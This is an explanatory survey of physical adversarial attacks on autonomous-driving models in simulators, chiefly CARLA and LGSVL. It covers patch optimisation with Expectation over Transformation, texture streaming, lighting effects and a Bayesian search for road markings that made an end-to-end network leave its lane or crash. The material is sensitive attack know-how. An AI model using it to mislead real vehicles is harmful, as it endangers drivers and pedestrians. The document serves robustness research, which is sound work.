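# Adversarial patches, billboards and projected light in driving simulators

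## What is a physical adversarial artifact, and why test it in a driving simulator?

A physical adversarial artifact is an object, print, marking or pattern of light that somebody places in a scene to make a perception or driving model err. It can be a sticker on a stop sign, black lines across a lane or the picture on a roadside billboard, if its maker chose the design for its effect on a model. The artifact affects the model only through the camera, without any edits to the image file. Researchers often test such artifacts in driving simulators, programs that render a town and send synthetic sensor data to the software driving a virtual car through it. Simulators let them check, without risking injury, whether a model's mistake makes the car run a stop sign, leave its lane or hit something.

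### From one image to a whole approach

The idea descends from the adversarial example: an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Take one photograph x of a stop sign and a classifier that assigns a probability to every class of object. The attacker picks a target class, say "speed limit", and calculates how the probability of that class changes with each pixel. He then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, while keeping the total change below a small bound ε:

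$$\max_{x'} \ \log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon$$

The altered photograph x′ may look unchanged to a person, but it solves the problem for only that one photograph. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that such images often lose their effect after a small change in angle or lighting, or with ordinary camera noise. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that this fragility led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a real threat.

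Now suppose that the attacker cannot alter the image and can only fix an adversarial patch to the sign. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed or displayed pattern whose pixels the attacker has optimised to mislead a model. If a car approaches at 36 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second, it captures 60 frames over 60 metres. The sign is tiny in the early frames, and large and off to one side in the last ones. The same patch has to work across most of the approach without adjustment. It need not be subtle, however. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, drop the requirement of invisibility on the ground that a car without a human driver has nobody on board to notice the patch.

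Athalye and colleagues' answer to the problem of many views was Expectation over Transformation (EoT), and most later work on patches builds on it. For the patched sign it reads:

$$\min_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L\big(f(t(p)),\, y^{*}\big) \,\big]$$

Here p is the patch. Each transformation t puts the patch on the sign and returns the camera image from a particular distance and angle, in a particular light. The network f processes that image. The loss L is small when the network's output is close to y*, the output the attacker wants ("speed limit", or no sign at all). T is the range of views, with a probability for each, and 𝔼 averages the loss over that range. Minimising over p means changing the patch to make this average as low as possible.

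Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the algorithm draws a fresh sample of views at each step and changes the patch in the direction that most improves the average over that sample. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next, because new poses took a lot of computation. They maximized the expected log-probability of the target class minus a penalty for visible change; reversing the sign and dropping the penalty gives the form above. The classifier assigned the target class to their altered versions of 1,000 flat images in 96.4% of randomly drawn views. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled an espresso in 59.

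EoT doesn't guarantee that a patch will work from any particular view. A patch that works from 60 metres down to 20 and then fails can have an excellent average loss, but a car that detects the sign at 20 metres still has room to stop. The attacker also has to choose the range T by guessing how printing, weather and optics will change the pattern. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object.

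The procedure needs the network's gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs and has to improve the pattern by trial and error, which takes many trials. Whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on which part of the system is meant. Wong and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded the weights of a car's vision network but knows nothing about the control code around it, so the attack is white-box for the network and black-box for the vehicle. Nearly every attack in the papers reviewed in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise assumed no prior knowledge of the driving system.

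### What lies between the network and the wheels

In a modular driving stack, separate stages handle detection, tracking, planning and control. A patch on a stop sign acts on the detector alone, so it changes how the car drives only if its effect persists through every later stage. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple modular stack built to accompany the simulator. One network labels every pixel as road, lane marking, moving object and so on, while another estimates whether the car is near an intersection. A rule-based planner with five states, one of them an emergency stop, then sets waypoints, the positions that the car should reach next. A PID controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake, using a standard feedback method that corrects in proportion to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A stack that obeys stop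 signs also needs a sign detector, and usually a tracker that links detections from one frame to the next.

An end-to-end driving model maps sensor input directly to controls or to a planned path. The term once meant a network that turned a camera image into a steering angle, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any learned system whose parts serve the final driving objective, including systems with internal maps and object lists.

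Even an end-to-end model is usually only one part of a driving agent, the complete program of networks, controllers and hand-written rules. Wong and colleagues catalogued nine open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. In six of them, the main network predicts waypoints. Two of those six, NEAT and TCP, have a rule that discards the network's direction and steers toward the next GPS target when the two differ too much.

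Component-level success is the share of frames in which the attacked network gives the wrong output, and system-level success is the share of drives that end in a violation, lane departure, unwanted stop or collision. If the detector misses the patched sign in 54 of the 60 frames, component-level success is 90%. But if the six correct frames fall between 20 and 15 metres from the stop line, the planner can still stop the car, and the drive counts as a failed attack.

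For years most papers reported only component-level results. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on the security of AI in driving, found system-level evaluation in 25.4% of existing works, and in just 7.4% of those on camera object detection, the most studied component. It also cites a case in which a component-level success rate of 98% could still be too low to disturb object tracking. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that errors can also spread and grow, because perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight. A tracker may absorb a brief error, while a network that steers directly may turn it into a swerve, so only a test of the whole system can show what happens in a given car.

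### Open loop and closed loop

Such a test also has to let the system drive. In an open-loop test, the network processes recorded or fixed frames, and its outputs do not affect later frames. For example, a human driver may have stopped at the sign in a recording, with the patch added afterwards. Even if the network misses the sign, the next frame shows the car slowing down because the human braked. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering and braking determine what its camera captures next. If the system misses the sign, the car holds its speed and the next frame comes from a metre further on.

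A small steering error may end the artifact's influence by turning the car until the artifact is out of view. It may also carry the car into a position that was rare in the training data, where, as Guan and colleagues explain, errors compound until the car leaves its route or crashes. Even in ordinary driving, good open-loop results need not mean good driving, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) warns, citing a comparison of 45 models.

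Researchers still use recorded data because they are cheap and show real streets. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches against recent end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. On one representative drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, while the off-road and wrong-way rates stayed at zero. Those zeros call for some caution because recorded frames do not change in response to the car's movements, so a drift that builds up over many frames has little chance to appear. *DriveE2E* (2025) points out that closed-loop simulation has a weakness too, because algorithms control the surrounding traffic and their reactions can be unstable or unrealistic.

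The field moved gradually from open-loop to closed-loop testing. Early attacks were tested on whether a classifier mislabeled an image, such as a photograph or a stop sign with stickers on it. In March 2019, Boloor, He and colleagues objected in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* that such work measured prediction error on static images or a fixed set of views and ignored the dynamics of a moving car. They painted black lines on a simulated road, let end-to-end models drive over them, and claimed the first end-to-end attacks on autonomous driving in simulation. Four years later, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported that all the earlier attacks it found on object detection in driving had still relied on per-frame misdetection rates.

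### Pasting, rendering or building

A researcher can test a candidate patch for a stop sign by pasting it into recorded images, rendering it in a simulator, or printing it and putting it on a real sign.

Pasting is the cheapest method and scales to thousands of images, but it is easy to do badly. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier studies for placing patches square to the camera, anywhere in the image, and ignoring lighting. Its benchmark has a separate perspective and lighting correction for each of 14,651 photographed road signs, so that a digital patch matches the tilt and brightness of the sign beneath it. Existing attacks failed on a majority of these images, although similar attacks had come close to 100% success on simpler benchmarks. Success on a simplified, synthetic version of the benchmark also correlated poorly with success on the realistic one.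 Even careful pasting doesn't test driving, because the photographs are fixed. The test is therefore open-loop and measures only component-level success.

Rendering the patch in a simulator lets the researcher test it during a drive. The researcher controls the position of every object and can repeat a drive exactly, once with the patch and once without, so any difference between the two comes from the patch. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) reports that an average simulated drive takes 20 to 40 seconds, which is short enough to make black-box search by trial and error practical. The drawback is that simulation is less realistic. Hingun and colleagues note that a varied set of digital scenes takes much labour to build and still looks synthetic. The test also involves no printer, paper or physical lens.

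Building the artifact brings in all of those at once, including effects nobody thought to model. It is slow and expensive, so samples are small. Results are also hard to compare because papers differ in printers, distances and lighting. Using a real car adds cost and danger, and Wong and colleagues object that the findings then apply only to one vehicle on one course. Many physical tests don't use a car. The 3D-printed turtle was a real object, but the experimenters photographed it and ran the classifier on the photographs, which is still an open-loop test. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests that are both physical and closed-loop, which are the hardest to arrange.

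The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an attack's effect in simulation and the effect of the same artifact when it is built and tested physically. The larger the gap, the less we can infer about real roads from a simulated crash.

### CARLA, LGSVL and the record of a drive

Most of this research on end-to-end models uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. It runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. A server computes the physics and renders the scene, while a client program runs the driving agent. In the closed loop, the client receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, and the server moves the car accordingly before it renders the next frame. Researchers can set the weather and sun, the traffic, and the number and position of the cameras. The first version offered 18 combinations of light and weather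 in two small towns.

LGSVL, later renamed SVL, came from LG's research laboratory in America and uses the Unity game engine. Rong, Shin and colleagues, who describe it in *LGSVL Simulator* (2020), designed it to connect to Apollo and Autoware, two complete open-source modular driving stacks, which made it a natural choice for testing attacks on a full stack. It can also bypass perception and give the planner the true positions of objects, which helps researchers tell perception failures from planning failures. LG suspended active development on January 1, 2022, but left the source code available.

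CARLA's maintainers have moved it to Unreal Engine 5.5, which produces more realistic camera images (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). A later release on the older engine can re-render scenes that a model has learned from real sensor data (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). Published attacks were often tested on versions older than both. Boloor and colleagues used version 0.8.2, and even Wong and colleagues' 2025 study used version 0.9.10, released in 2020.

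A simulated drive produces a log. Boloor and colleagues ran CARLA at ten frames a second, with 60 to 100 frames in a typical run. For every frame they saved the camera image, the car's speed and the model's predicted steering, acceleration and braking. They also saved the percentage of the car's area in the wrong lane or on the sidewalk, and the force of any collision. The CARLA Leaderboard adds scores for a whole route, covering lane infractions, deviation from the route and the share completed. Wong and colleagues also recorded the attacked network's inputs and outputs. With such a log, a researcher can find the frame where the network first erred, check which command the agent sent, and see where the car went.

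## How is a patch, marking or billboard put into the simulated world?

The experimenter places the pattern, which starts as an image file, on a surface in the simulated town, where the car's camera captures it. The pattern's size, shape, brightness and colours change in the process. Some of these changes also happen to a printed poster on a real street, while others come from the graphics engine or the experimenter's shortcuts.

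### From image file to camera frame

When a researcher puts a patch from a PNG file on a billboard in CARLA, the engine loads the file as a texture, an image that it can stretch over an object. The billboard is a mesh of flat polygons, and each corner of the mesh has a pair of UV coordinates that set which point of the texture belongs there. The texture is part of a material, the set of properties that determines how the surface responds to light, including how glossy or transparent it is and whether it glows. For a poster, the texture supplies the diffuse colour, the share of red, green and blue light that a matte surface reflects.

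For every frame, the engine estimates how much light reaches each point of the surface. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, list the settings that a CARLA user can change, among them the position and colour of the sun, the light from the sky, cloud, rain and fog. If we leave out gloss and constant factors, the light L that leaves a point on the billboard is

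$$L = aE + m$$

where a is the diffuse colour (from 0 to 1), E is the incoming light and m is any light that the material emits by itself. A printed poster has m = 0.

The virtual camera's position, field of view and resolution determine how large the billboard appears. A billboard W metres wide that squarely faces the camera from Z metres away is about fW/Z pixels wide in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For an image 800 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, f is 400.

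After that comes post-processing, which turns the computed light into ordinary pixel values:

$$I = T(kL)$$

The exposure k brightens or darkens the whole frame, and the tone curve T compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range that an image file can store. The driving agent may crop the frame, shrink it and rescale its colours before the network processes it.

### What this does to the pattern

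The most obvious loss of detail comes from distance. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) puts patches of 150 by 300 pixels on billboards measuring 3.7 by 7.4 metres, so each pixel of the pattern covers about 2.5 centimetres. At 60 metres, the camera in the example above has only 49 pixels for the billboard's 300 columns. The engine therefore averages about six columns into one, a step called texture filtering, usually by reading from a smaller copy of the texture. This turns a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels grey. The camera doesn't have a pixel for every column until it is about 10 metres from the billboard.

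A patch lying on the road loses much more detail because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. With the same camera mounted 1.5 metres above the road, a two-metre square centred 20 metres ahead appears 40 pixels wide but only three pixels high. Detail along the direction of travel almost disappears until the car is close. This is a reason to build road patches from large blocks. The patches that Wong and colleagues streamed into CARLA had only 12 to 18 pixels a side, and each of those pixels covered a square at least 12 centimetres wide.

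Anti-aliasing smooths jagged pixel edges by blending the border of the patch with the road or wall around it. Some methods also blend in earlier frames, which can smear the pattern as the car approaches.

Exposure and tone mapping change the patch's colours. With automatic exposure, k depends on the rest of the frame, so the same patch can grow darker when a bright sky comes into view. The tone curve can also flatten contrast in strong light. With the simple curve T(x) = x/(1+x), for example, dark squares with a = 0.1 and light squares with a = 0.9 come out at 0.09 and 0.47 when kE is 1, so the light squares are about five times as bright as the dark ones. When kE rises to 5, the values are 0.33 and 0.82, and the ratio falls to about two and a half. The patch looks washed out even though its image file is unchanged. Real engines use more elaborate curves, but these also flatten contrast at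 the bright end.

### Two routes into CARLA

Early versions of CARLA could not show a new picture in the scene. Version 0.8.2 could only place objects from its own library of vehicles, pedestrians and props, so Boloor and colleagues modified the simulator's source code. They created a flat canvas of 200 by 200 pixels and laid copies of it over the road at turns, intersections and other places of interest in CARLA's two maps. They then compiled and packaged the modified simulator.

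While the simulator runs, the canvas repeatedly reads a PNG file from a web server. The file has an alpha channel, which sets each pixel's opacity, so everything except the painted line can be transparent and let the asphalt show through. A script can generate a line, save the file, run a drive, read the result and replace the file with the next candidate. This made it practical to try hundreds of patterns, and Boloor and colleagues ran up to 16 copies of the simulator at once on eight graphics cards. But moving an attack to a street without a canvas requires editing the map and repackaging the simulator.

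The newer route is texture streaming, in which a client program replaces the texture of an object already in the scene. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) gives a short example and mentions adversarial attacks as a use. The program gets the names of all objects from the simulator and selects one. It copies the image pixel by pixel into a texture object, flipping it vertically, and sends that to the chosen object as its diffuse colour. The later tutorial, CARLA's *Change textures through the API*, follows the same steps with an image the user has edited in a drawing program. This method works without rebuilding the simulator, and the texture can change during a drive. The pattern needs an existing object whose UV coordinates lay the image out sensibly.

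Wong and colleagues report streaming their patches into CARLA 0.9.10, but CARLA's changelog lists the functions for painting objects at run time as new in 0.9.13. They may have carried the functions back into the older version or used another mechanism. Anyone who wants to repeat the work can't tell which from their description.

Road markings can also be added to the road's material. CARLA's *Material customization*, part of the documentation for version 0.9.11, explains how to paint the road by blending textures through masks, without having to consider UV coordinates. The painting is done in the Unreal editor, so this method suits a fixed marking better than a search through many candidate markings.

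### Optimising a pattern for an engine without gradients

A black-box search can use CARLA directly. White-box optimisation also needs the derivative of the camera image with respect to each pixel of the patch, which CARLA's renderer does not supply. Researchers therefore optimise the patch on a substitute for the renderer and use CARLA for the final test.

Wong and colleagues first drove each agent through the chosen place without a patch, five times on the straight road and eight times at the turn, and saved the camera frames. They used the patch's position and size to calculate where its four corners would fall in each frame, then warped the patch into that shape with a perspective transformation. The calculation runs in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that tracks derivatives, so the optimiser can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the error in the predicted path.

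The objective contains more than the attack itself:

$$\min_{p} \sum_{x \in X} \alpha A(M(x+p)) + \beta\,\mathrm{NPS}(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(p) + \eta\,\mathrm{SAL}(p)$$

X is the set of saved frames, and x+p stands for a frame with the warped patch in it. M is the network, and A is small when the network's output is what the attacker wants, such as a short path that stops the car. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. TV (total variation) penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which filtering would remove. SAL penalises patterns that stand out. The Greek letters set the weight of each term.

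The optimised patch will work in CARLA only if the warped copy resembles what the engine later renders. The geometry is easy to match because the camera's position and optics are known exactly. Wong and colleagues blurred the copy slightly, by a random amount, to allow for resolution and anti-aliasing. They also multiplied brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A patch optimised without these corrections failed to stop the car. But a margin of ten percent is far too small to cover the difference between shade and full sun.

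### Lit, unlit and emissive patches

Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's lighting bleached the colours of their patches in daytime scenes. They tried to build a model to predict how each source colour would appear, then gave up and switched off the lighting on the patch.

A lit material reflects light, so L = aE and the patch darkens in shadow and brightens in the sun. An unlit material takes its colour from the emissive term m, the light that the surface gives off by itself, whatever the value of E. Wong and colleagues set the shading model of the base material to "Unlit" and used the patch image, multiplied by 255, as the emissive colour. Small colour differences remained. Exposure and tone mapping may account for some of them, because both normally still apply to unlit surfaces. The shading model is a property of the material, not the texture, so somebody has to change it in the Unreal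 editor before the streaming starts.

The patch in Wong and colleagues' simulations gives off the same light at noon, at dusk and under a tree. Moving the sun changes only the patch's surroundings and perhaps the camera's exposure. Their tests, which they describe as covering several lighting conditions, therefore cannot show whether sunlight would wash out the pattern, whether a passing truck's shadow would break it, or whether it would work at night. Their imagined attacker prints the patch and sticks it to a road, sign or building, and the optimisation penalises unprintable colours. But no printed sheet behaves like the simulated patch, whose nearest physical counterpart is a glowing panel set into the asphalt.

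Removing the lighting matters less for Wong and colleagues' main question, which was whether a misled network changes what the whole agent does. It takes away one obstacle for the attacker, so when an agent's rules still keep the car in its lane, bleaching can't be the explanation. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because we do not know how well it would work under ordinary light.

Liu, Singh and colleagues wanted the scene's light to affect the patch in full. They compared three ways to put the same kind of patch into a CARLA street scene. A patch pasted straight into the finished image had no shadow on it, although it stood on a shaded part of the sidewalk. The second method, from an earlier dataset called DAPRICOT, puts a plain green sheet in the scene, measures how the light changes the green, and applies the same change to the patch before pasting it in. The result looked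 more realistic but still artificial, and the method can't wrap a pattern around a three-dimensional object. The third method streamed the patch as a texture onto the green sheet, and the engine then gave it the same shadows and reflections as everything else. They compared the methods only by how the images look, and left a large-scale study of how well the attacks work under each method to later research.

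A patch can still work when the simulator lights it like any other object. Nesti and colleagues rendered theirs this way under five of CARLA's weather presets, with the sun behind the camera, to the side and behind the billboard, and the weather made no particular difference to how well the attacks worked. This is hard to reconcile with the bleaching that Wong and colleagues saw, but the two tests differed. A billboard stands upright and catches the sun at a different angle from a road. Nesti and colleagues also counted any increase in the network's error, which is easier to achieve than a stop command. They left out night, fog, puddles and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on such conditions. Sensitivity to light therefore probably depends on the surface and the goal of the attack, and researchers have to test it for each new patch.

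### CARLA-GeAR, PASS and MetAdv

CARLA-GeAR, a tool by Nesti and colleagues, automates the billboard procedure for perception networks. It uses the most detailed town in CARLA 0.9.13. The tool places a car at random positions around a chosen billboard, or behind a truck with a patch on its back, and saves the image with the correct answer, such as the true outline or distance of every object. It covers four tasks: labelling every pixel, detecting objects in the image, locating them in three dimensions from a pair of cameras, and estimating depth. The test is open-loop because the car is placed at each position and never drives.

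The most useful feature of Nesti and colleagues' method is its control. For each scene, they optimise a patch on 100 patch-free images, then produce three test sets of 50 images: one with the optimised patch, one with a random pattern and one with an empty billboard. All three use the same random seed, so the traffic, pedestrians and camera positions match exactly. If detection gets worse with both patterns, the billboard may simply be a distraction. Only the difference in detection between the optimised and random patches measures the effect of the optimisation.

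The patches' measured effect on one of the pixel-labelling networks depended heavily on the scene and was small in six of the ten. The standard object-detection score also barely changed in scenes where the patch visibly disrupted the output, which Nesti and colleagues attribute to the score itself. Before testing, they had to adjust three of the networks to CARLA's images, which differ from the photographs used in training.

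CARLA-GeAR is still openly available, and others have reused its scenes. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tests a defence against patches on one of its billboards, with different objects placed around the billboard. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) offers a comparable CARLA dataset for patterns painted on cars and uses it to test three attacks against three detectors.

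PASS, the closed-loop platform presented in *SoK*, is built on the LGSVL simulator. It has six modules: the driving system, the vehicle and its world, a bridge that carries sensor data and commands between the two, attack plugins, defence plugins, and a module that calculates the results. The interface for physical attacks loads flat or three-dimensional objects into the running simulation at any position, so a research group can test a new stop-sign pattern with the same driving system, streets and measures as earlier patterns.

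The first case study in PASS, which covered three published stop-sign attacks, shows that an attack can be simulated without rendering its pattern. *SoK* reports that two of the attacks worked about as well in the simulator as in the original papers; one fooled the detector in 66.4% of frames, against 63.5% originally. The third had no public code, and attempts to rebuild it fell short of the published success, so PASS had no working pattern to render. Instead, it made the detector miss the sign at random, with the probability that the original paper gives for each distance and angle. This is a reasonable way to study the tracker and planner, but it assumes the published rates are right, so it can't test whether the pattern would still work if the light, camera or road changed.

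*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MetAdv, a newer platform built on CARLA 0.9.15. Its upper layer provides common commands for attacks and evaluation, its middle layer sets up scenes, controls the virtual vehicle and produces its sensor data, and a third layer connects the simulation to physical vehicles. To put patterns on the bodywork of cars, MetAdv draws the adversarial texture with a differentiable renderer, which supplies the derivatives missing from CARLA, and draws the unchanged background with CARLA's own renderer. The optimiser can then work on a curved car body, where warping a flat rectangle would fail. However, the light on the car has to match the light in the street, and the three-page description contains no measurements of how well it does.

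### Repeating an older result

Because the renderer takes part in the attack, a new version of the simulator can change the result. The published tests are spread over several versions:

| CARLA version | Engine | Used by | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8.2 | Unreal Engine 4 | Boloor and colleagues | New objects need a modified build |
| 0.9.10 (2020) | Unreal Engine 4.24 | Wong and colleagues | Precedes the official texture functions |
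| 0.9.13 (2021) | Unreal Engine 4.26 | Nesti and colleagues | Adds texture changes at run time |
| 0.9.15 | Unreal Engine 4.26 | MetAdv | Same engine generation as 0.9.13 |
| 0.10.0 (2024) | Unreal Engine 5.5 | | New lighting, post-processing and physics |
| 0.9.16 (2025) | Unreal Engine 4.26 | | Adds optional generative rendering |

CARLA 0.9.10 and 0.9.13 run on different versions of Unreal Engine. CARLA moved to Unreal Engine 4.24 with version 0.9.9 (CARLA, 2020) and to 4.26 with version 0.9.12 (CARLA, 2021). The second move altered the rendering pipeline and dropped support for OpenGL, an older graphics interface. A patch tuned to the colours of 0.9.10 may look slightly different in any later version.

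Version 0.10.0 changes far more. According to CARLA's *Release 0.10.0*, it has a new lighting system and new post-processing settings, so both E and T in the formulas above are different. The most detailed town has new buildings, potholes and speed bumps. The physics engine is also new, so the car may follow a slightly different path under the same steering command. If an old attack fails there, the cause could be the patch, the difference between the new images and those the driving network was trained on, or the way the car moves. It is sensible to repeat the attack in the original version before moving to the new one, and to check there that the agent still drives properly without a patch before adding one.

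In April 2026, CARLA's news page still listed 0.9.16 as the latest release. This version keeps the older engine, which makes it the easier one to move to from 0.9.13 or 0.9.15. It can also pass CARLA's output through Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that, according to MattRoweEAIF, generates variations of weather, lighting, vehicles and architecture from a text prompt. In adversarial tests, the model may redraw the patch along with the street, and even a small change to the pattern could remove its effect.

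Results from LGSVL are harder to repeat because LG no longer develops the simulator. Anyone repeating a PASS experiment has to get the old code running and find the maps and vehicle models that went with it. Moving the experiment to CARLA avoids that problem but changes the renderer, camera and car physics all at once, so a different outcome would be weak evidence about the original attack.

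## How are road markings found that push an end-to-end driving network off course?

An attacker who can only paint lines on the road must choose their position, angle and spacing to make a driverless car miss a bend. Testing each design takes a full drive in CARLA. The simulator provides no gradients, so the attacker can't tell from a failed drive whether to rotate the lines clockwise or move them a metre to the left.

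Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tried two ways to find such markings. In 2019, Boloor and colleagues kept the simulator in the search and used a statistical model to choose each new drive. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) avoided using the simulator for most of the search by drawing the markings into recorded camera frames with a differentiable formula. Both methods also had to deal with the network's ability to steer back after a first error.

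### How the attacked network recovers from errors

Both groups concentrated on the imitation-learning network supplied with early versions of CARLA. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. The network receives one camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed, and a command such as "follow the lane" or "turn right at the next intersection". Eight convolutional layers detect visual patterns in the image. The command then selects one of four branches, each trained for its own manoeuvre, and that branch outputs the steering and speed controls. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The network has no memory of earlier frames, so it computes the controls afresh for each one.

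Imitation learning trains a network to match the commands of a recorded human driver. A good driver rarely drifts out of his lane, so a network trained only on good driving may never learn how to get back. Codevilla and colleagues therefore added noise that gradually pushed the steering to one side during some recordings, and let the driver correct it. They trained the network on his corrections but not on the noise. Only 12 minutes of the two hours of recordings contained noise, but leaving those minutes out cut the share of completed trips from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in a new town. A one-fifth-scale truck with the same kind of network needed 8.67 human interventions per run without the noisy data and 0.67 with it.

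This training makes the attack harder. If a painted line makes the network steer left for half a second, the car drifts left, and the next frames resemble those on which the network learned to steer right. The marking has to cause the infraction before the network corrects the drift, or keep misleading the network from the new angle.

### Turning a marking into a few numbers

Boloor and colleagues chose plain black lines because they are easy to paint and resemble skid marks. They drew the lines on the canvas they had added to CARLA's roads and kept the length, width and colour fixed, so they could describe a single line with two numbers, its position across the canvas and its rotation. A pair of parallel lines requires a third number for the gap, and two lines that can turn independently require four numbers.

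In their first paper, Boloor and colleagues tested lines across a grid of positions, angles and gaps. Pairs of lines caused more severe infractions than single lines, and right-hand bends were much easier to attack than left-hand bends or straight roads. Some patterns worked against both of CARLA's end-to-end networks, one trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The reinforcement-learning network was easier to mislead.

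A grid search requires many more drives as the number of parameters grows. With a spacing of 20 pixels, Boloor and colleagues put the number of drives at about 375 for a single line, 1,440 for a parallel pair and 12,960 for two independent lines. At 20 to 40 seconds per drive, searching two independent lines on one stretch of road would take three to six days on one copy of the simulator.

### Choosing a score

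A search also needs a score for each drive. Scoring a crash as one and everything else as zero works poorly, because most patterns score zero, and one that almost causes a crash scores the same as one that has no effect. Boloor and colleagues compared three alternative scores that change gradually.

Here θᵢ is the steering command in frame i with the marking on the road, and θᵢ⁰ is the command in the same frame of a drive without it. The sums are over the frames where the marking is visible.

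$$J_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i \theta_i \qquad J_{\text{abs}} = \sum_i \left| \theta_i - \theta_i^{0} \right|$$

The attacker maximises the steering sum J_sum to send the car right and minimises it to send the car left. The absolute steering difference J_abs counts every departure from the normal commands, whatever its direction, so the attacker can't choose the side on which the car leaves its lane. The remaining score, path deviation, ignores the commands and compares positions:

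$$J_{\text{path}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \left\lVert p_i - p_i^{0} \right\rVert^2}$$

Here pᵢ is the car's position in frame i with the marking, and pᵢ⁰ its position in the same frame without it.

The steering sum was the only score used in the first paper. It seemed reliable on the right-hand bend, where the patterns with the lowest sums closely resembled those that caused the hardest collisions. The score's weakness appeared when Boloor and colleagues used it to guide a search on other roads.

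### Bayesian optimisation

Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to avoid searching the full grid. This method is meant for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to choose the next trial.

The model is a Gaussian process. For any untested pattern δ, it gives a predicted score μ(δ) and an uncertainty σ(δ). It assumes that similar patterns get similar scores, with a correlation that depends on the distance r between their parameters:

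$$k(r) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right) e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r/\ell}$$

The length ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Two patterns have a correlation of about 0.52 at distance ℓ and only about 0.03 at 3ℓ. A drive therefore provides a lot of information about slightly different lines and almost none about very different ones.

The next pattern is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, y_max:

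$$u(\delta) = (\mu - y_{\max})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern similar to the best one has a predicted score of 10.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, which gives an expected improvement of 0.50. A pattern from a barely explored region has a predicted score of only 9 but an uncertainty of 3, which gives an expected improvement of 0.76. The algorithm tries the second pattern because it has a fair chance of being much better. It then adds the new score to the model and repeats the calculation.

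Each search used 400 drives with random patterns to tune the model, then 600 drives that the model chose. On all three types of road, it found successful patterns at about the same rate as a purely random search for the first 400 drives and much faster afterwards. With 1,000 drives each, the guided search also outperformed the grid search.

### Results by turn and by score

The following table gives the share of the 600 guided drives that ended in any infraction, and the share that ended in a collision:

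| Score | Left bend: infraction / collision | Straight road: infraction / collision | Right bend: infraction / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 81.8% / 0% | 1.0% / 0% | 27.8% / 9.5% |
| Path deviation | 35.4% / 0% | 76.2% / 2.5% | 42.8% / 24.0% |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8% / 0% | 77.3% / 7.5% | 100% / 95.2% |

When the absolute steering difference was the score, 95.2% of the right-bend drives ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on the straight road. On the left bend, the car entered the opposite lane almost every time but never left the road or hit anything.

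These percentages mainly show how well each score guides the search and how easily an attack can succeed on each type of road. They don't measure the chance that a painted line will crash a car. Once the algorithm finds a pattern that works, it tests many similar ones, so the 600 drives are far from independent.

The steering sum guides the search poorly because commands with opposite signs cancel out. On a straight road where the normal command is zero, a marking might produce −0.3 for three frames, making the car swerve into the opposite lane, before the network recovers and outputs +0.3 for the next three. The steering sum is then zero, as it would be if the car had never swerved, while the absolute steering difference is 1.8. Boloor and colleagues saw this pattern on the straight road, where the sum for a successful attack first rose and then fell sharply as the car steered back. The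 sum therefore did not favor such attacks, and only 1% of the drives in that search produced an infraction.

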